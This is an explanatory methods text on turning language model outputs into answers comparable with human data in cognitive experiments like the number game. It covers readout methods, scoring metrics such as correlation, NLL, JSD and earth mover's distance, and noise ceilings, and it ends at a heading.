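A person in the number game reads a question and clicks yes or no. To get a comparable answer from a language model, a researcher has to write the experiment as text and choose how to turn the model's next-token probabilities into an answer. The wording of the text and the method of conversion can each change the result, even with the same model and the same human data.

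### From a session to a prompt

A prompt contains the instructions, the stimulus and the permitted responses. For the number game, it might read:

> A computer program generates numbers from 1 to 100 according to a rule. So far it has generated 16, 8, 2 and 64. Is it likely to generate 32 next? Answer Yes or No.

The CogGym software builds its prompts automatically. Each prompt opens with a fixed statement that the model is a participant in a cognitive science experiment, then gives the instructions and stimulus that people saw, and ends with a template for the answer. The template for a rating puts the number before a brief reason, so the reason cannot influence the number.

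Converting an experiment for CogGym takes about an hour on average. An AI agent drafts the specification, and a researcher compares it with the original experiment and sends back corrections. Wu and colleagues also asked the researchers who ran the original studies whether any change in presentation could affect how people behave.

The prompt above gives the model one set and one target, with no record of earlier questions. The Mechanical Turk workers instead went through 15 sets in a row, with 30 targets each. By the tenth set, a worker may have formed expectations about what rules the programs follow, or may be tired. Someone who has just accepted 20 and 40 may also accept 60 to be consistent. None of this can affect the model's answer when each question is a separate query. Asking about many targets in one prompt is cheaper and somewhat closer to the human session, but each answer then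 depends on the text of the earlier ones.

The alternative is to give the model a transcript of a participant's whole session. In the word-recognition example from Binz and colleagues, the text begins with the instructions, including what each key means. It then lists each string of letters, followed by the key the participant pressed, in double angle brackets. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains that, before each trial, such a prompt contains everything the participant has seen and chosen so far, and that it starts afresh with the next participant.

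With a transcript, the model can use a participant's earlier answers to predict that person's next one. If a participant who saw {66, 78} has accepted 20 and 44, the model has good evidence that the same participant will also accept 10. A fresh query gives the same probability for everyone, which the researcher can compare with the response proportion. A researcher can also fill the transcript with the model's own choices instead of a participant's, a difference that mattered in the dispute over Centaur.

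Descriptions of the number game word the question differently. Lake and colleagues describe it as asking whether the program is "likely to generate this number next". The published summary by Bigelow and Piantadosi refers to numbers that are likely to belong to the set, and Bazigaran and Sohn describe a judgement about whether the target belongs to the same concept. People evidently did not take the first wording literally, but a model that did could answer no to almost every target.

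### Next-token probability

The most direct way to read a model's answer is to stop at the end of the prompt and look up the probabilities of the possible answers. This takes a single computation and no random sampling. The result is the probability that the model's next word will be "Yes", which is not the same as the model's degree of belief that the target fits the rule. A model could be only moderately confident in a rule and still say yes every time, as would a person who says yes whenever their confidence is above 0.5.

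The same answer can appear in several spellings, so the researcher adds up their probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) does this for capital and small initial letters, with and without a space in front. Some of the probability also goes to tokens that are neither yes nor no. A common solution is to consider only the valid answers:

p(yes) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

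where P(yes) and P(no) are sums over all spellings. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.42 |
| "yes" | 0.18 |
| "No" | 0.10 |
| "no" | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.28 |

Then P(yes) is 0.60, P(no) is 0.12, and p(yes) is 0.60 / 0.72 = 0.83.

This calculation assumes that the remaining 0.28 of the probability would divide between yes and no in the same proportion. But some or all of it may belong to openings such as "Based on the pattern", after which the model could give either answer. The true probability of a yes could therefore be anywhere from 0.60, if all of those texts ended in no, to 0.88, if they all ended in yes. The normalised figure becomes less informative as the share of other text grows, so that share is worth reporting too.

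Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the option a model chooses in its written answer. They put 414 multiple-choice questions about public issues to six models trained to follow instructions. In the Llama 2 family, the letter and the written answer disagreed on 66.2% of questions for the smallest model and 13.3% for the largest. Some responses began with a pleasantry such as "Sure", and others were refusals.

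Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement between the first-token method and the written answers in most cases, but showing them an example of the format often increased it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% when the prompt only included the instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were more evenly distributed. A number-game prompt with a sample trial that ends in "Yes" could introduce a similar bias.

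The mismatch also affected scores on factual questions. The smallest Llama 2 model got 41.0% right in its written answers but 34.9% by the first-token method. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers when the question's format changed, except in a model whose two kinds of answer agreed.

These models are now old, and a prompt that asks for a bare yes or no is easier to follow than many survey questions. But newer models can still have extremely concentrated first-token probabilities. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined how models begin their solutions to mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995. Yet it solved nearly as many problems when forced to start with a less probable token, even the twentieth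 most probable, so its near-certainty was about how to begin rather than about the solution.

Researchers can reduce the problem by adding a prefix such as "My answer is" before they read the probabilities, or by blocking every token that is not a valid answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested both remedies on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They simulated 32 million answers to political surveys with eight readout methods, and varied the order of the options and whether the options had letters. They then scored how well the answers agreed across these variations, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For the largest models, plain first-token probabilities scored 0.27. Adding the prefix raised this to 0.32, and blocking invalid tokens raised it to 0.53. Having the model write its choice in a fixed format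 gave 0.74.

A method that always returned the first answer on an alphabetical list would produce perfect agreement, so high agreement alone doesn't show that a method is good. But the fixed format also predicted individual people's answers better than first-token probabilities did on three of the four surveys. On the fourth, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

### Repeated sampling

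A researcher can let the model answer many times and count the answers instead of reading the probabilities. If eight out of ten runs produce a yes, the estimate of p(yes) is 0.8. This method handles preambles and unusual phrasings easily because the researcher classifies the finished answer, but refusals still need a separate rule.

The drawback is random error. With n runs, the standard error of the estimate is

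√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model's true probability of answering yes is 0.83, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 0.12. The estimate can only be a multiple of 0.1, and there is about a 16% chance that all ten answers will be yes. A hundred runs reduce the standard error to 0.04, and about 350 reduce it to 0.02.

In the number game, the human proportions are just as noisy, because each combination of set and target has about ten answers. If a model and the human population both had a true probability of 0.83, the difference between the proportions from ten sampled answers and ten human answers would have a standard error of 0.17, so a gap of 0.2 on a single item could easily arise by chance.

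Averages over many items are much more stable. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of runs for Gemma 4 26B from 5 to 50, its overall match with human averages on text experiments barely changed. But this model's answers hardly varied between runs, so there was little random error to remove. A model with more varied answers might need more runs.

Sampling estimates the model's own probabilities only at temperature 1. Lower temperatures exaggerate the model's preferences, and higher ones weaken them. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, a temperature of 0.5 raises the larger one to 0.96, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.69. The spread of the answers is therefore hard to interpret if the researcher doesn't report the temperature.

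Even at temperature 1, current models tend to repeat themselves. Wu and colleagues compared the variability of repeated runs with that of human participants on the same items. Variability was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. This is partly because human answers come from people with different expectations, whereas every run comes from the same system. The lack of variety is still a real property of the models' behaviour, not a measurement error.

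### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write a long reasoning text before they answer. For these models, the probabilities at the end of the prompt describe how the reasoning will begin, so they say nothing direct about the answer. The probability of a yes is now a sum over every text that the model might write on the way:

p(yes) = Σ p(r) × p(yes | r), over all reasoning texts r

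Here p(r) is the probability that the model writes the reasoning text r, and p(yes | r) is the probability that it then answers yes. There are far too many possible texts to sum over them all. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sum to define a model's answer probabilities at any point in its reasoning, and estimates them by generating many independent continuations and counting the final answers.

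The probability read after a single reasoning text can be far from the model's overall probability of saying yes. Suppose a model sees {16} and has to judge 10. In 30% of its reasoning texts it settles on "even numbers" and then says yes with probability 0.99. In the other 70% it settles on "powers of two" and says yes with probability 0.01. Overall, p(yes) is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.30. A researcher who reads the probability after one text will see either 0.99 or 0.01 and conclude that the model is almost certain.

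Averaging these readings over several reasoning texts gives the right result, but it is hardly better than counting the answers. In this example, it would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 5%, because nearly all of the variation comes from which reasoning text the model writes.

Experiments show the same pattern. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that uncertainty decreases as a reasoning text progresses, whether or not the final answer is correct. Confidence at the end is therefore poor evidence that the model would reach the same answer again. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues give an example in which 12 is the most probable answer at first, but 18 becomes more probable later. Someone who looked only at the end would not know that the model had nearly answered 12.

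As a shortcut, *STEP* (2026) cuts the model's reasoning off at a chosen point, adds the words "Final Answer:" and reads the probabilities of the options. This is fast, but it measures what the model would answer if it had to stop there. With no reasoning text at all, the method gives the model's immediate answer, which can be quite different from the one it gives after reasoning. For example, Hagendorff and colleagues found that a prompt to use algebra greatly reduced how often GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer.

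Bazigaran and Sohn mainly used OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers. They obtained a yes or no for all 100 targets in each of the 255 sets and repeated this ten times, for a total of 255,000 answers. Sampling was appropriate for such a model, although with ten runs, each proportion has the random error described above.

### The single most likely answer

Many studies set the temperature to 0 and record one answer per item. In the example where "Yes" has a probability of 0.42, the recorded answer is yes, so the response proportion is 1, compared with 0.83 from the probabilities. This method takes little compute and is nearly repeatable, but it records the same answer whether yes is barely more probable than no or is certain.

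Taking one answer per item at temperature 0 is suitable when the researcher has reduced the human data to a majority vote, or wants to know whether a model gets a factual question right. It is a poor choice for comparing response proportions, because the model's proportion for each item can only be zero or one. Bazigaran and Sohn saw an extreme form of this in Llama 3 8B, which at temperature 0 often accepted nearly every number or, in some cases, none. This became less pronounced at higher temperatures.

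The most likely token does not always belong to the most likely answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.25 and "No" 0.35, a program at temperature 0 will pick "No", although the two spellings of yes add up to 0.55. Reasoning models have a similar problem. At temperature 0 they write one reasoning text and give the answer it reaches, but most of the other texts they might have written could reach a different answer.

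### Verbalised distributions

A researcher can also ask the model to estimate how a group of people would respond. CogGym's version of this prompt keeps the same opening statement, instructions and stimulus. It changes only the answer template, with an instruction to give a probability for each option instead of answering as one participant. For the number game, the model might write that 30% of people would say yes to 10 and 70% would say no. This readout, called a *verbalised distribution*, measures the model's prediction about people, while the other readouts measure its own answers.

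A model's written statements about probabilities may not match the probabilities it uses to pick its words. Hu and Levy (2023) showed this with language tasks in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. One way to test whether a model has learned English grammar is to give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Another is to quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If a model reported its own predictions perfectly, both tests would give the same result.

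Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, comparing the probabilities the models assigned to text with their answers to questions about language. The models nearly always performed best when measured by direct probabilities, and the two sets of results diverged further as the question became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about language does not show that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

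Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, extended the test to 21 open models. They found no good evidence that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

However, a model's written estimate tends to predict the distribution of people's answers better than its next-token probabilities do. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, began by telling models the bias of a coin and asking them to simulate a flip. The next-token probabilities of heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The models came much closer when they wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probabilities directly.

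They then asked models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women had answered questions about politics, cultural values and books. The table gives the average distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

| Model | Next-token probabilities | 30 answers in one text | Verbalised distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
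| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Guessing that every option is equally popular gives a distance of 0.363, which is better than all three results from next-token probabilities. Those probabilities alone would suggest that GPT-4 is worse than useless at predicting public opinion, but its written estimates were among the best in the study. Most of GPT-4's problem was overconfidence. Rescaling its probabilities with a temperature setting reduced the distance to 0.273. The same correction barely helped Llama 3 70B, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation.

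Later work on newer models also favours verbalised distributions. Ahnert and colleagues found that they consistently matched the distribution of survey answers best, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted the method for this reason. In CogGym, which covers reasoning experiments and not only opinions, the median distance between Gemini 3.1 Pro and people on text experiments was 0.29 with ten sampled answers and 0.11 with verbalised distributions. Sampling gave the larger distance in 91% of those experiments.

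Despite this advantage, the verbalised distribution does not suit every purpose. A researcher who wants to pilot a study or forecast survey results may care only about accurate prediction. But an accurate forecast is much weaker evidence that a model generalises from {16} as people do. A model may have learned from its training text that people favour round numbers and reflect that in its estimate without favouring them in its own answers, just as a psychologist can correctly predict that most people will fail a puzzle and still solve it.

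### Which readouts closed models permit

The companies behind closed models let researchers send prompts and receive text, but do not release the models. Repeated sampling, single answers and verbalised distributions need only text, so they work with any model, as long as researchers can set the temperature when it matters.

Next-token probabilities are harder to obtain. OpenAI stopped letting users request the probability of an arbitrary token from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted. As of 2025, according to Ahnert and colleagues, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. That is usually enough for a yes-or-no question. If "No" is missing from the list, its probability is at most that of the twentieth token, which may be less than one in a million when the model is very confident. Treating it as zero then barely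 changes a response proportion, although it can ruin a score that uses logarithms.

These limits affect which models each comparison includes. Binz and colleagues needed the probability of every key a participant pressed, so they used the open Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, including their base models. Wu and colleagues used written answers, so they could include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but nearly all of their 50 models are post-trained. Because the two projects differ in both the models they tested and how they read the models' answers, a difference between their results could come from either.

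## Scoring the match between model and human answers

A score is a single number that summarizes how much a model's answers differ from people's. Each score measures particular kinds of difference, so the same model can look close to people on one score and far from them on another.

In one CogGym item, two of 11 people said that 41 was likely after seeing {15, 39, 35}. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes all ten times, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. Wu and colleagues suggest that people hedged between "odd numbers" and a looser idea such as "numbers in the teens and thirties", which 41 does not fit. They picked this item because the gap between people and models was so large, which means it is not typical.

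### Correlation, R² and root-mean-square error

The most common score is the Pearson correlation, r. For each item i, let hᵢ be the human response proportion and mᵢ the model's probability of a yes, with averages h̄ and m̄ over all items. Then

r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²)

The correlation is 1 if the points (hᵢ, mᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. It is high when the model gives higher probabilities to the items that more people accept. Because the formula subtracts each average and divides by each spread, r stays the same if a constant is added to every model answer or if every model answer is multiplied by the same positive number. For this reason, *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a tutorial on the statistics of such scores, recommends a measure like mean squared error when predictions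 must be in the same units as the data.

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of that measure:

RMSE = √(Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)² / N)

where N is the number of items. It is 0 only if every model answer equals the human proportion. Because it squares the differences, one large error counts for more than several small ones. The table compares three invented models with people on four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | r | RMSE | Concordance |
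|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | | | |
| Shifted model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Stretched model | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Roughly right model | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The shifted model has a perfect correlation even though it accepts every item at least half the time and most people reject all four. The roughly right model is never off by more than 0.1 but has the lowest correlation. Correlation and error can rank models differently on real data too. In the number-game comparison by Lake and colleagues, a Bayesian model had a higher correlation with people than one of the neural networks (0.66 against 0.54) but a larger RMSE (0.302 against 0.221).

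The last column is the concordance correlation coefficient, which combines both aspects:

2 × cov(m, h) / (var(m) + var(h) + (m̄ − h̄)²)

This measure of agreement falls when the model's and people's ratings differ in average or spread. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports it with the RMSE and a rank correlation to distinguish matching the pattern of people's ratings from matching their size. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the items. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a related measure, the intraclass correlation, and found that it was much lower than the ordinary correlation on one dataset.

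R² needs some care because two formulas share the name. In CogGym it is the square of r, so the shifted model would score 1. Elsewhere it often means

1 − Σ(hᵢ − mᵢ)² / Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²

which gives the shifted model −11.8. Squaring r also removes its sign. A model that rejects whatever people accept, with mᵢ = 1 − hᵢ for every item, has an r of −1 and a squared correlation of 1.

The correlation also depends on how researchers enter yes-or-no items. Wu and colleagues count each option of a multiple-choice question as a data point, so a yes-or-no item contributes both its proportion of yes answers and its proportion of no answers. The model and human averages are then both 0.5, so the correlation no longer ignores a general lean towards yes. This scoring lowers the shifted model's correlation from 1 to −0.49, which gives a squared correlation of 0.24.

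### Negative log-likelihood

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) compares the model with individual answers instead of proportions. For one answer, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the person actually said. If a proportion h of the people said yes and the model's probability of a yes is m, the mean over their answers is

NLL = −[h × ln(m) + (1 − h) × ln(1 − m)]

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for 41. Each of the two people who said yes adds 0.01 to the total, and each of the nine who said no adds 4.61, for a mean of 3.77. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 has a mean of 0.69. The lowest possible mean on these 11 answers is 0.47, which a model gets when its probability matches the human proportion of 2/11.

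Reversing the logarithm makes these numbers easier to interpret. A mean NLL of 3.77 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.02 for the answers people gave, compared with 0.50 for the coin flip and 0.62 for the human proportion. (These are geometric means.)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalizes confident errors heavily. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to one of two answers, its NLL is 0.68 lower than a coin flip's when the person gives that answer and 3.91 higher when the person gives the other. A model that always assigns 0.99 to the same answer therefore does better than a coin flip only if people give that answer more than about 85% of the time.

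NLL suits models that read a participant's earlier choices, because it can use a different probability for each person. But it depends only on the probability of the chosen answer, so on a seven-point scale it is the same whether the rest of the probability was on neighbouring or distant ratings. If an answer takes several tokens, researchers add up the NLL of each token, as in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026). Longer answers then tend to have a higher NLL, so values from experiments with different answer formats are not comparable. Totals are also not comparable with means. Over the 11 answers about 41, the 0.99 model has a total of 41.5 and the coin flip has a total of 7.6.

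### Clipping and lapse rates

The 0.99 in this example is an assumption. All ten runs of each model produced a yes, so the estimated probability of a no is 0, and −ln(0) is infinite. A single human answer that the model never produced makes the score for the entire dataset infinite.

A common solution is *clipping*, in which the researcher raises any probability below a small limit to that limit, and lowers any probability above one minus the limit to one minus the limit. The choice of limit can largely determine the result. The mean NLL for 41 is 3.77 with a limit of 0.01, 5.65 with a limit of 0.001, and 11.3 with a limit of one in a million.

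Ten identical answers are too few to support any of these numbers. A model that says yes 74% of the time will give ten yeses in about one of every 20 sets of ten runs, and its true NLL on this item would be only 1.16. More runs reduce the problem. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) estimated probabilities from 150 responses for each of 300 human decisions. Every human choice appeared at least once among the responses, so the scores needed no correction.

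A lapse rate serves a similar purpose. Lake and colleagues mix each model's prediction with random answering, as described earlier for the Bayesian model, and fit the rate for every model they compare. A lapse rate of 0.15 lowers a predicted yes probability of 1 to 0.925, which gives an NLL of 2.13 for 41. Unlike clipping, a lapse rate changes every prediction, and researchers can estimate it from data instead of choosing it. They should estimate it from separate data, because fitting it to the test answers would make the model look better than it is. A high fitted rate can also make an overconfident model look acceptable, so the rate is worth reporting with the score.

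### Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance

Researchers who want to compare whole distributions of answers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It measures how far the human distribution, P, and the model's distribution, Q, are from their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) × log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) × log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

where k runs over the possible answers, and terms with a probability of 0 count as 0. For 41, the human distribution is 0.18 yes and 0.82 no, a certain yes is 1 and 0, and their average is 0.59 and 0.41. The two sums are 0.51 and 0.76, so the JSD is 0.63.

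| Model's probability of a yes to 41 | Absolute error | Mean NLL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (the human proportion) | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 3.77 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.82 | infinite | 0.63 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) cannot exceed 1, so it needs no clipping, and it barely changes when the probability a model gives an answer rises from 0.99 to 1. For the same reason, it does little to distinguish a model that gives a common human answer a very low probability from one that gives it zero.

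Some papers report the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. When the answer to 41 is yes with certainty, the divergence is 0.63 and the distance is 0.80. When yes and no are equally likely, the divergence is 0.08 and the distance is 0.29. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Wu and colleagues call theirs a divergence in the main text and a distance in an appendix.

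A JSD can also cover a whole set of examples. Bazigaran and Sohn calculate one value per set and average over the sets. With 100 targets, a researcher can either calculate a JSD for each target's yes and no proportions and take the mean, or rescale the 100 proportions of yes answers to add up to 1 and treat them as a single distribution. With rescaling, a model that answers yes half as often as people do for every target has a JSD of 0.

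JSD treats the answers as unordered categories, which is a drawback for ratings. If everyone chooses 2 on a seven-point scale, a model that always answers 3 and a model that always answers 7 both have a JSD of 1. The *earth mover's distance* takes the order into account. It is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. For a scale with K equally spaced points, this is

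EMD = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of human and model answers at or below point k. The model that answers 3 has an EMD of 1 and the model that answers 7 has an EMD of 5. Dividing by the length of the scale, 6, gives 0.17 and 0.83. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) applies the same idea to survey questions, with a cost equal to the number of steps between two options.

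When there are two possible answers, the normalised earth mover's distance (EMD) equals the absolute error, so answering yes to 41 with certainty gives an EMD of 0.82 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.63. CogGym uses EMD for sliders and JSD for multiple-choice questions, then averages them into one score. Part of the difference between two experiments may therefore come from their answer formats.

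### Sampling noise in the human data

Even a perfect model would not get a perfect score, because a proportion from a limited number of human answers has the same kind of random error as one from repeated runs of a model. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, an answer that is yes with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The sum of n independent answers has n times this variance, and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², so the proportion has variance

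p(1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and ten answers, the variance is 0.021, so a model that gives exactly 0.3 will have a typical error of about 0.145 (the square root of the variance) on this item. The typical error is 0.158 for p = 0.5 and 0.07 for p = 0.05. An RMSE of 0.15 on the number-game data may therefore be close to the best possible result, although the exact limit depends on how many items have proportions near 0 or 1.

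On average, the squared error on an item is the model's own squared error plus this noise:

(m − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

Researchers can estimate the noise as h(1 − h)/(n − 1) and subtract it from the squared error. For the number 41, a model that answers yes with certainty has a squared error of 0.67. The estimated noise is 0.015, so chance accounts for only about 2% of that error.

When an item is chosen for its large gap, chance has probably made that gap larger. If half of all people would accept 41, a sample of 11 would include two or fewer yes answers about 3% of the time. The true proportion may well be higher than 18%, but it is extremely unlikely to be close to the models' 100%.

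NLL and JSD also have limits on the best score a model can achieve. On an item with p = 0.3 and ten answers, a perfect model has an average JSD of about 0.02. For NLL, the 0.47 in the example is too optimistic, since the proportion 2/11 comes from the same answers it is used to predict. It is fairer to predict each person's answer from the other ten people's answers. The two yes answers then each get a predicted probability of 0.1 and the nine no answers each get 0.8, which gives a mean NLL of 0.60. This figure is too pessimistic, because ten people provide only a rough estimate of the true proportion. Over many items, the best achievable score lies between the two.

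*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) uses this leave-one-out method to measure the accuracy of individual predictions. About 30 people had picked the odd one out in each of 1,000 triplets of objects, and the method predicts each person's choice from the most common choice among the others. For 41, it would predict "no" for everyone and be right for nine of the 11 people. A model that gives everyone the same prediction could not do better on those answers.

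### Split-half reliability and the noise ceiling

For a correlation, the limit depends on how much the true proportions vary between items compared with the noise. Let S be the variance of the true proportions across items and E the average noise variance of the measured ones. The *reliability* of the measured proportions is

S / (S + E)

If the true proportions in a number-game sample have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the typical noise is 0.13, the reliability is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.0169), or 0.79.

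Nobody knows the true proportions, so researchers estimate the reliability by splitting the participants at random into two halves. They calculate the proportions in each half and correlate them across items. Each half has half as many answers and therefore twice the noise variance, so the expected correlation is r = S / (S + 2E). The Spearman–Brown correction recovers the reliability of the full sample:

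2r / (1 + r) = 2S / (2S + 2E) = S / (S + E)

Researchers usually repeat the procedure for many random splits and average the results.

The reliability is also the correlation one would expect between two full samples of people. A perfect model can do better than this, because its predictions contain no sampling noise. Its covariance with the measured proportions is S, its own standard deviation is √S, and that of the measured proportions is √(S + E), so

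r_max = S / (√S × √(S + E)) = √(S / (S + E))

The highest possible correlation, or *noise ceiling*, is therefore the square root of the reliability. In the number-game example above, it is 0.89. The highest possible squared correlation is the reliability itself, 0.79.

In a political survey, a model correlated more strongly with half of the human respondents than the other half did. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split the respondents into random halves 1,000 times. On a measure related to ideology, the two halves had an average correlation of 0.35 with each other, while a fine-tuned model had a correlation of 0.47 with a half. The model was still below the ceiling of √0.35, or about 0.59, which is the correlation a perfect model would be expected to have with a half.

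Many researchers overlook the square root and treat split-half reliability as the maximum correlation. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* warns that it is the maximum explained variance, and its review of the literature suggests that the mistaken reading is the most common one. The consequences can be large. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked listeners whether two recordings came from the same speaker. Like the number game, their dataset has yes-or-no judgments, with a median of ten per item. The reliability was 0.705, and the best model explained 61% of the explainable variance, which corresponds to an R² of 0.43 and a correlation of 0.66. Someone who took 0.705 as the highest possible correlation would conclude that the model had reached 93% of the ceiling.

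CogGym's human reference is also lower than the true ceiling. Wu and colleagues apply the Spearman–Brown correction and then square the result, which gives an average of 0.93 for text experiments. This is the R² expected from another sample of people, while a noiseless model could reach about 0.96.

More answers per item raise the ceiling, but with diminishing returns. If r₁ is the expected correlation between two single raters, the reliability of an average over n raters is

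n × r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × r₁)

*SCRIBE* (2026) uses this formula to estimate that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item for ratings without context and 25 to 29 for ratings in context.

Reliability also depends on which items the researcher includes. Tang and Groh collected about 37 judgments for each pair of clips from a single recording, but the reliability for these pairs was only 0.59. Nearly everyone heard the same speaker, so the proportions hardly varied from pair to pair. Pairs of clips from different recordings had about as many judgments and a reliability of 0.85 or more. In the number game, targets that almost everyone rejects would have low reliability for the same reason, even though their proportions are measured precisely.

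The split-half calculation assumes that every item has the same number of answers and that the errors in those answers are independent, and it becomes unstable when the halves barely correlate. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) examined this and other methods for brain recordings and found that each underestimates the true ceiling in some settings. One common alternative underestimates the ceiling when people respond to the stimuli differently. When the estimate is too low, a model that appears to have reached the ceiling may still have room to improve.

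If the model's proportions come from a few runs, they are noisy too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) adjusts for this with

r_max ≈ √(human reliability × model reliability)

With a human reliability of 0.79 and a model reliability of 0.90, the highest correlation one could expect is 0.84, compared with 0.89 if the model were perfectly reliable.

### What averages hide

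A model can match the average human answer without answering the way any person does. If half the participants set a slider to 0 and the other half to 100, a model that always answers 50 has no error on a score that compares means, but its normalised EMD is 0.5 and its JSD is 1.

The model's average can be just as misleading. In another CogGym item, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51, and participants judge the probability of each of ten possible prices. People put about 19% on exactly $51 and also considered much higher prices plausible. In five of ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 put 90–95% on $51. In the other five, it gave all ten prices the same value, which amounts to 10% each. The average across runs is about 50%, which is not close to the answer in any run.

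Pooling items from different sets can produce a correlation that does not exist within any of them. Suppose the proportions of people who accept two targets are 0.6 and 0.8 after one set, and 0.1 and 0.3 after another. A model gives 0.8 and 0.6 for the first pair and 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The model reverses the order within each set, so the correlation within each is −1. Across all four items, however, the correlation is 0.72, because the model correctly gives higher values after the first set. Lake and colleagues calculate their correlations over 5,100 combinations of set and target, so their results partly reflect differences between sets.

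Calculating a score for each set or experiment and averaging the results avoids this problem, but small experiments then count as much as large ones. Chance also inflates their R² values more. Predictions unrelated to the human answers have an expected R² of about 1/(N − 1) in an experiment with N items, or 0.1 with 11 items. In CogGym, random answers have an average R² of 0.07 on text experiments, so 0.07 is a better baseline than 0.

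Finally, many answers from one person are not worth as much as the same number of answers from different people. In the number-game dataset, each of the 606 workers gave 450 answers, and someone who tends to say yes does so throughout. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of c, and each person gives k answers, the effective number of answers for estimating the overall proportion of yes is the total divided by

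1 + (k − 1) × c

Even with c = 0.05, the 272,700 answers would carry about as much information as 11,600 independent ones. The imbalance can be greater when participants choose how much to do. The ten most active of Tang and Groh's 1,290 listeners gave 30% of all judgments.

Treating all answers as independent makes the error bars too narrow, and a researcher may then declare one model better than another because of a few participants' habits. A standard remedy is to resample participants rather than individual answers. A program draws 606 participants at random from the original 606, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score using all the answers of each participant drawn. The spread of scores over a thousand such draws shows how much the result depends on who took part. Wu and colleagues' error bars for individual experiments come from resampling the questions instead, so they don't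 account for the choice of participants.

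## How models perform on the number game

In the studies so far, language models' answers in the number game have been less like people's than those of Tenenbaum's Bayesian model. A small neural network trained to imitate the Bayesian model and then tuned on human data has predicted people's answers most accurately. The studies used different human data, scores and ways of getting answers from the models, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking.

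### An early comparison with GPT-4

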